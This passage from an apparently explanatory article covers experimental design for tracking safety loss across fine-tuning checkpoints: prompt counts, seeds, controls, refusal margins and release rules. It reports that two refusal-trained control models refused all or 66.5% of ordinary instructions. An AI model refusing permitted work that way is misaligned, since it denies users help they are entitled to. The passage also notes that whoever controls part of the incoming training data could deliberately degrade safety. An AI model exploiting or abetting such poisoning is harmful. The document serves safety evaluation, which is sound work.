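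### How many prompts and how many runs

The number of test prompts determines how small a change each checkpoint can reveal. To distinguish two rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$, in 80% of experiments at the usual 0.05 significance level, each model needs about this many prompts:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Distinguishing a 1% rate from a 5% rate takes about 280 prompts per model. Distinguishing 1% from 2% takes about 2,300, while distinguishing 10% from 50% takes fewer than 20. A small test can therefore detect a collapse in refusal but will often miss the start of a gradual decline.

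Testing many checkpoints also makes a false positive more likely. With nine independent comparisons at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false positive is 37% if nothing has changed. Dividing the significance level by nine solves this problem, but distinguishing a 1% rate from a 5% rate then requires more prompts, about 470.

Choosing the worst checkpoint after seeing the results also biases the estimate, because the lowest of several noisy scores tends to be too low. On Split-MNIST, De Lange and colleagues found that the largest drop in accuracy within 100 updates averaged 20.8 points when they used all the test images and 27.8 points when they used only 100 per task. A sample of 1,000 gave almost the same result as the full set. In a safety study, researchers could avoid this bias by retesting the worst checkpoint on new prompts.

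Testing on more prompts does not make up for too few training runs. Fraser and colleagues found a nine-point difference between two seeds under identical settings. If the standard deviation between seeds were four points, a single run could easily be four points from the average, even with unlimited prompts. Averaging five runs would reduce the standard error to about 1.8 points.

With five seeds, nine checkpoints, 470 prompts and two datasets (the one under study and a control), the experiment would need about 42,000 replies. That is practical with a keyword test and, for many laboratories, with a judge model too.

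### Controls and measurements

Any fine-tuning changes a model, so comparing a checkpoint only with the original model can make ordinary adaptation look like a loss of safety. Studies should therefore include a control run with the same number of steps, learning rate and seeds, on a dataset as similar as possible to the main one except for the feature under study.

*Safety Offset Learning* reports that, at step 25, the weight changes from fine-tuning on damaging data and on a matched harmless control had a cosine similarity of 0.62 in the matrices compared. Much of the early movement was common to both runs, so a large weight change alone would not have revealed which model was becoming less safe.

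Researchers should still report how far each checkpoint has moved, using the learning rate summed over the steps so far and the KL divergence from the original model. They could also report a measure of movement within the network, but it would need the same control.

Tests at each checkpoint should measure both the rate of replies judged harmful and a continuous margin between fixed good and bad answers, because the margin can reveal shifts that don't appear in any reply. In *Safety Offset Learning*, two wordings of the same 658 prompts differed by 16 on average in the log-probability of a fixed refusal sentence, but the model did not visibly refuse either wording. Sampled replies alone would not have distinguished these prompts from ordinary ones.

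The test set also needs harmless requests, to catch a model that refuses everything. Two control models in the same study had an attack success rate of 0% after training on refusals. In a separate test of 200 ordinary instructions, one refused all of them and the other refused 66.5%.

Finally, researchers could take the model they plan to release, give it one more update on each of several ordinary datasets, and repeat the safety test. This check follows from the work of Bakman and colleagues, and it should use more than one kind of data because their maths update had so little effect. It could reveal a weakness that no test of the unchanged model could find, although passing it would not prove that the model is robust.

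### Does anyone use the models in between?

One objection to testing intermediate checkpoints is that companies release only finished models. If refusal rates collapse for fifteen steps during training and then recover, users never interact with the unsafe version.

This objection is largely right for a company that trains a model once, tests it thoroughly and never changes it again. The company should test the final model most carefully, and a temporary spike may be irrelevant to that model. The speech experiments support this, because avoiding the early collapse did not prevent the later damage.

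Fine-tuning has no standard end point. One user may train on ten examples for five steps and another on 50,000 examples for a thousand, so one user's intermediate checkpoint can resemble another's finished model. Following Schreiber and Goldstein's advice to stop early also means deliberately releasing an intermediate checkpoint. A developer who does this needs to know whether that checkpoint lies on a stable part of the curve or in the middle of a spike.

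People who download a fine-tuned model may not know how much training it has received. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes organisations that reuse models from public collections, often with incomplete information about how the suppliers trained them. These organisations can test the model they receive, but they cannot assume that results from a much longer or shorter training run apply to it.

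Some systems have no final model. Bakman and colleagues note that developers update language models periodically and that some methods adapt a model's weights while it is in use. Each update produces the version that answers the next user, so even a brief loss of safety can matter. De Lange and colleagues add that someone who controls part of the incoming data could deliberately cause such a drop by suddenly changing that data.

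Huang, Wan and colleagues turned this concern into a release rule for driving models. If training raises a model's sensitivity above a set multiple of its original level, the developer should not use that version until the sensitivity has come back down. They also require a driving test before release, which proved necessary on a real vehicle. One model drifted out of its lane on both test drives, even though fine-tuning on local data had reduced its planning error and neither of their monitors had raised an alarm.
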